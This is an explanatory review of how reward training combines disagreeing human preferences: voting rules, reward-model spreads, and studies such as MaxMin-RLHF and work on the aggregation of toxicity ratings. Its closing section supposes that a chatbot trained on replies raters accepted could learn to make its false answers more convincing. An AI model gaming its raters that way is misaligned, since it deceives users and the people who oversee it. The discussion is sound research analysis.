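The comparison was easy to win, however, because the single function could only predict 100% for one response. For a pair with a 60% majority, its squared error was therefore at least 0.16. An ordinary reward model trained on soft labels can predict 60% directly, but the researchers did not compare against one. Even always predicting an even split would have a lower squared error than the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, and in MultiPref it is 63%.

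A reward model can match the share of people who prefer each reply in a pair without identifying the real groups behind those shares. Suppose half of people rank three replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit of pairwise votes and suggest asking people to rank several responses or choose the best of them.

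A developer can train a separate chatbot on each function instead of training one compromise. The developer could then show users an answer from each chatbot, let them choose one, or pick one at random according to the weights. This takes more computing power because each function and each chatbot needs its own training run.

### Disagreement among people, or ignorance in the model?

A wide spread could mean that people disagree about a response or that the model can't predict their judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend it to represent disagreement, which they note doesn't disappear with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues interpret it as the model's confidence, but say it can also capture disagreement among raters. Developers should address the model's uncertainty by collecting more data or improving the model, but more data can only help them measure disagreement more precisely.

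Training doesn't separate disagreement among raters from the model's own errors, because a wide spread reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction whatever the cause. If a model scores one response 1 point above another, with a spread of 0.5 on each score, and raters choose the lower-scored response, the loss is 2.5. With a spread of 2 on each score, the loss is 1.0. The model will therefore learn wide spreads for any kind of text where it often predicts the wrong winner. That could include specialist answers that all experts accept but a small model can't follow.

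Sets of reward functions have the same problem, since their outputs may differ either because people disagree or because each function has different errors. Their training data also contain chance variation. If 60% of people prefer one response to another and four raters judge each pair, even a perfectly calibrated set would have an average squared error of 0.06 against the recorded vote shares.

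Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that predicted spreads contain some information about real disagreement, since their best models identified split votes better than chance, though not reliably. A developer could learn more by training the same model several times on different samples of the data. Differences between the trained models' means come mostly from limited data and should shrink as the dataset grows. The remaining spread may still include careless answers or raters without an opinion, so repeated items are needed to identify those.

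The most direct check is to have a large panel give graded plausibility ratings to a few hundred replies, then compare the spread of the panel's ratings with the model's spread. The sample should include difficult technical replies that competent raters agree about and everyday replies that divide them, like the tram reply. If the model's spread is wide for both kinds, a developer can't use it to find disagreement.

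## How does the aggregation rule change what the trained model does?

The aggregation rule can greatly change a trained chatbot's behaviour, but not always because it keeps or discards disagreement. In one experiment with human ratings of toxicity, keeping every rating reduced toxic output about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one label per item, as majority voting does.

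### What each rule rewards

Suppose three visitors and two locals rate how much sense three replies to the traveller make, on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the locals know that the airport has no tram.

| Reply | Each visitor's score | Each local's score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the last tram | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| B: take the tram, or a taxi if you miss it | 9 | 4 | 7.0 |
| C: take a taxi | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

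Majority voting puts A first, because three of the five people prefer it to each alternative. Averaging the scores puts B first. A rule that favours the worst-off group puts C first, since neither group scores it below 6. Dropping split votes leaves nothing to train on, because the panel splits three to two on every comparison. Training on the full distribution of votes also puts A first, but with smaller gaps between the rewards.

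Those smaller gaps may disappear in the last step of training. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for moving away from the starting model. For any two replies, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β).

If 60% of people prefer one reply, the reward gap that fits their votes is 0.41. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either reply. With β at 1, the trained model writes the preferred one 60% of the time, which matches the vote. With β at 0.1, it does so 98% of the time. Using majority votes from panels of five would widen the gap to about 0.77 and raise that 98% to above 99.9%, so under strong optimisation, individual votes and majority votes lead to nearly the same behaviour. Fang and colleagues' method, which chooses replies by a low point on the predicted spread, instead penalises replies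 that divide people.

### Is any rule neutral?

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose an aggregation rule deliberately, with help from voting theory. In its example, 23 people rank three options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
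| 2 | C, B, A |

Each of the three options wins under a different rule. Borda count, which ordinary reward training implicitly follows, gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head, which here produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It drops the narrowest win, A's over B, and puts B first.

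In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem has no perfect solution. He required a rule to handle any set of rankings, produce a consistent overall ranking and respect unanimous preferences. The rule also had to rank any two options using only how people rank those two. With three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions let one person decide everything. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, which fits numerical rewards instead of combining rankings, but still concludes that no way of combining different people's preferences is value-neutral.

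Some rules are better than others for a given purpose, such as limiting how much one rater can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose three people honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6. The person who gave it a 3 can lower the mean from 5 to 4 by answering 0 instead, but the median stays at 6. Conitzer and colleagues' paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much such differences matter in a trained chatbot.

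### Five rules on the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the aggregation rule directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated the replies on a five-point scale for five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and helpfulness but not plausibility, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting even differences between "agree" and "strongly agree".

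To compare the rules, the researchers used DPO to train seven open models on the toxicity ratings. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Vicuna and Guanaco families. All were "uncensored" versions or versions modified to stop them refusing requests. After training, GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the same models before this training.

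| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Mean, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

The 53% means that one reduction (0.242) was 53% larger than the other (0.158), not that one model's output was 53% less toxic than the other's.

The rules also produced different amounts of training data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings in all, but averaging or voting left only 1,761 labels, and raters were unanimous on about 260 items. Ali and colleagues don't report matching these amounts, so lack of data may explain much of the poor result from training on unanimous items.

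Preserving disagreement can't easily explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both rules leave one label per item. A more likely reason is that three people choosing among five options often have no majority. If they answer 1, 3 and 4, the mean rounds to 3, but the tie-break in majority voting picks one of the three answers at random. Majority voting was therefore often the same as picking one rater at random, and those two rules gave similar results. The experiment provides little evidence about majority votes from larger panels or on yes-or-no questions.

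Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. Their results support using all the ratings, but averaging worked, which suggests that a model can benefit from minority answers without learning that people disagreed. The toxicity score also comes from a single AI judge, which matched two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses. The score doesn't show whether the raters in the minority would prefer the resulting chatbot.

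Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, which is 22% more than binary ratings (0.198). Three-point ratings reduced it by 0.225. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original answers, and the binary version left out neutral ones, so some of the 22% difference may come from the binary version having less data. People who see only two options might also answer differently.

The choice of optimizer made the largest relative difference. The team compared DPO with GRPO, which generates several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When they trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 0.159, about eight times as much as GRPO (0.020), and improved emotional awareness about three times as much. The team compared one setup of each method, so GRPO might do better with other settings.

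How the team combined ratings affected the models' toxicity more than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. That difference was less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote.

### Does dropping split votes always hurt?

The weak result for unanimous items contrasts with Skywork's success in filtering preference pairs. But Skywork still had plenty of data after filtering, and its raters checked facts first. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a similar trade-off when filtering out inattentive users instead of split votes. Stricter filtering improves the data but leaves less of it.

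In image generation, *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) treats minority labels as harmful and gives them less weight. It reports better scores for the image model trained this way. But if those scores measure what most people like, they can't show whether the model became worse for people with minority preferences.

Studies that look at minorities separately find that the trained model serves them worse. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B with DPO and tracked the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses. The gap grew for the most common preferences, but for the least common ones it stayed negative and fell further. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found, in a controlled setting, that averaging served minority groups systematically worse.

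For most demographic groups, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found rules that identified content the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A majority vote would erase those safety judgments. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained a hate speech classifier on majority labels and found it overconfident on contested posts. The paper acknowledges that a two-to-one split may only mean that one rater misread the post.

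### Several acceptable answers, one training target

*Hidden Consensus* examines how the rule changes the training target, without training a model. Twenty Malaysians judged three AI replies to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt's replies and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more people. A rule that picks one winner discards the other accepted replies. For example, a reply could reasonably date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

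The paper presents the 79% as evidence of plural acceptability, but random acceptance could produce nearly the same figure. People accepted 65% of all replies. If each person had accepted each reply with that probability, regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two replies with majority support. People's written reasons are better evidence that their choices reflected different cultural or practical viewpoints.

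The winner was also often arbitrary, because on 44 prompts two or more replies tied for the most support. Reply A won 57 prompts and reply B won 36, although people accepted B slightly more often overall. This could happen if the researchers broke ties in favor of the reply with the earlier letter. A reward model trained on winners chosen this way would learn preferences that nobody expressed.

Reward models also predict preferences less well when several answers are acceptable. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a popular open reward model on 150 pairs of replies. For each pair, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each reply. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 for prompts with several.

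The researchers then retrained the model to widen the reward gap when votes were more lopsided, by minimising

−log sigmoid(r of the chosen response − r of the rejected response − m),

where m is 0 for an even split, 0.4 for a vote of seven to three and 1 for a unanimous vote. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63, and the other barely changed. But the votes came from ten samples of a language model, and the test compared the reward model with people's guesses about others. The team didn't use it to train a chatbot.

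A change in labels doesn't always change the final result. In *Whose Gold?*, two pools of raters disagreed substantially about individual comparisons but produced identical rankings of six chatbots. The same amount of disagreement would have changed a ranking of ten chatbots 86% of the time.

### Training for the worst-off group

In an early attempt to protect minorities, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, trained a chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group it served worst. Their method works as follows:

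1. Divide people into groups and train a reward model for each. If the groups are unknown, assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain the models, and repeat until the groups settle.
2. Find the group with the lowest average reward for the chatbot's current replies.
3. Train the chatbot to increase that group's reward, then return to step 2.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a chatbot trained on one shared reward must serve a particular group less well than one trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. The table shows how well a single reward model predicted the choices of two simulated groups.

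| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When majority data outnumbered minority data ten to one, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than guessing would. A chatbot trained on this mix beat its starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards but only 45% by the minority's. A chatbot trained with MaxMin beat it 58% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's.

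This overstates the benefit, because MaxMin appears to have learned from groups of equal size. A single-reward chatbot trained on equal groups scored 56% and 52%. The test had only 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the replies. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later found that MaxMin's replies scored worse with the minority group as that group's share of the data fell.

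The method also requires identifying which group is worst off. Choices between replies don't determine the zero point of each group's rewards, so comparing the groups' averages may mean little. Ratings on a shared scale would help only if both groups used it the same way. Another risk with plausibility is that a group may give low scores to true replies that contradict its mistaken beliefs.

According to *APPA* (2026), learning can stall if training considers only the worst-off group, while an average can hide poor results for some groups. Its rule gives more weight to badly served groups and returns to the average once rewards are nearly equal. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared a similar adaptive rule with the minimum, the maximum and the average. The adaptive rule gave the best balance between fairness and overall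 performance.

### Training a model to answer like a crowd

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a 1-billion-parameter language model to match the full distribution of human answers. One dataset contained 1,506 multiple-choice survey questions on topics such as politics and religion. Before training, the average distance between the model's answers and people's was 0.22, where 0 is a perfect match. Adjusting the model's confidence by the same factor on every question reduced the distance to 0.17. Fine-tuning on the human distributions reduced it to 0.13 on questions the model hadn't seen.

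The other dataset, from the game show *Family Feud*, is closer to plausibility. When 100 people had to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. As in a cloze task, these answers show what comes to mind first, and an answer that nobody gives can still be plausible. Training on 10% of the questions reduced the average distance on unseen ones from about 0.74 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The model still couldn't produce any of the human answers for about 20% of questions, down from 30%.

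What the model learned from surveys on one topic usually carried over to others. For instance, training on questions about politics made its answers about trust in institutions more like people's. But survey training lowered its score on a test of general knowledge, while training on *Family Feud* raised it. The model trained on *Family Feud* often stopped jokes before the punchline and cut off about a third of its short stories.

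Jo considers these side effects unpredictable. The lost punchlines probably have more to do with the format, because *Family Feud* answers are only a few words long and the model learned to stop early. A model trained only on the most popular answers might have the same problem, but Jo didn't train one for comparison. The study shows that a small model can learn a crowd's answers, but not whether this works better than training on the majority's choice.

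### What should a chatbot do when people disagree?

A chatbot that matched the panel's votes on replies A and C would recommend the tram to 60% of travellers and a taxi to the other 40%. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answer might be fairer on controversial questions, since any one answer leaves something out, but it would be a poor way to give travel advice. The chatbot could instead pick a side, hedge, present several views or ask a question. None of the experiments above trained a chatbot to do each of these and compared how well it served people, so the evidence is indirect.

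Training with one reward encourages the chatbot to pick a side, and stronger optimisation makes it do so more consistently. Picking a side is reasonable when someone can check the answer, but harder to justify when raters disagree because their values differ, as with the psychiatrists who disagreed about reminding users that they were talking to an AI.

Conitzer and colleagues propose presenting several views by choosing a small set of replies that represents the voters well and combining them into a list of typical answers. They haven't tested this. *Hidden Consensus* gives an example of how a single-winner rule could discourage replies that present several views. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted practical advice and two also accepted a reply that balanced moral principle against career obligations, but only the practical advice would have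 become the training target.

Clarifying questions work best when the user can supply the missing information, such as the name of the airport. Yet the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested scored these questions lower than replies that covered several interpretations. If people's ratings followed the same pattern, training on them would discourage clarifying questions even when they were needed.

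A hedge can describe people's opinions ("Many people would find this plausible") or the chatbot's own knowledge ("I'm not sure there is a tram"). A split vote among raters directly supports only a statement about opinion. Training a chatbot to sound uncertain whenever raters disagreed would make it hedge about facts it could look up.

### Answers that sound plausible but are false

If raters can't check an answer, they can only judge whether it seems right. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's replies are false, and raters accept 90% of the true ones but half of the false ones. Keeping only accepted replies lowers the share of false ones to 12%, but raters believed every false reply that remains. Training the chatbot further on the accepted replies could teach it to make its mistakes more convincing.

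Two studies of reward data give some reason to expect training to make a chatbot's false answers more believable, though neither followed a chatbot through training to check. De Langis and colleagues' raters often skipped the later parts of replies, and Skywork's raters produced more useful labels when they had search tools and full guidelines.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that diverse groups can judge facts well by voting, partly because someone is more likely to notice what others miss. But a majority vote becomes more reliable with size only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If 40% of people know that the airport has no tram, the majority of a random panel of five will be right 32% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time. Keeping all 101 answers would record how many panelists believe there is a tram, but a developer would still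 have to check the timetable to find out whether there is one.
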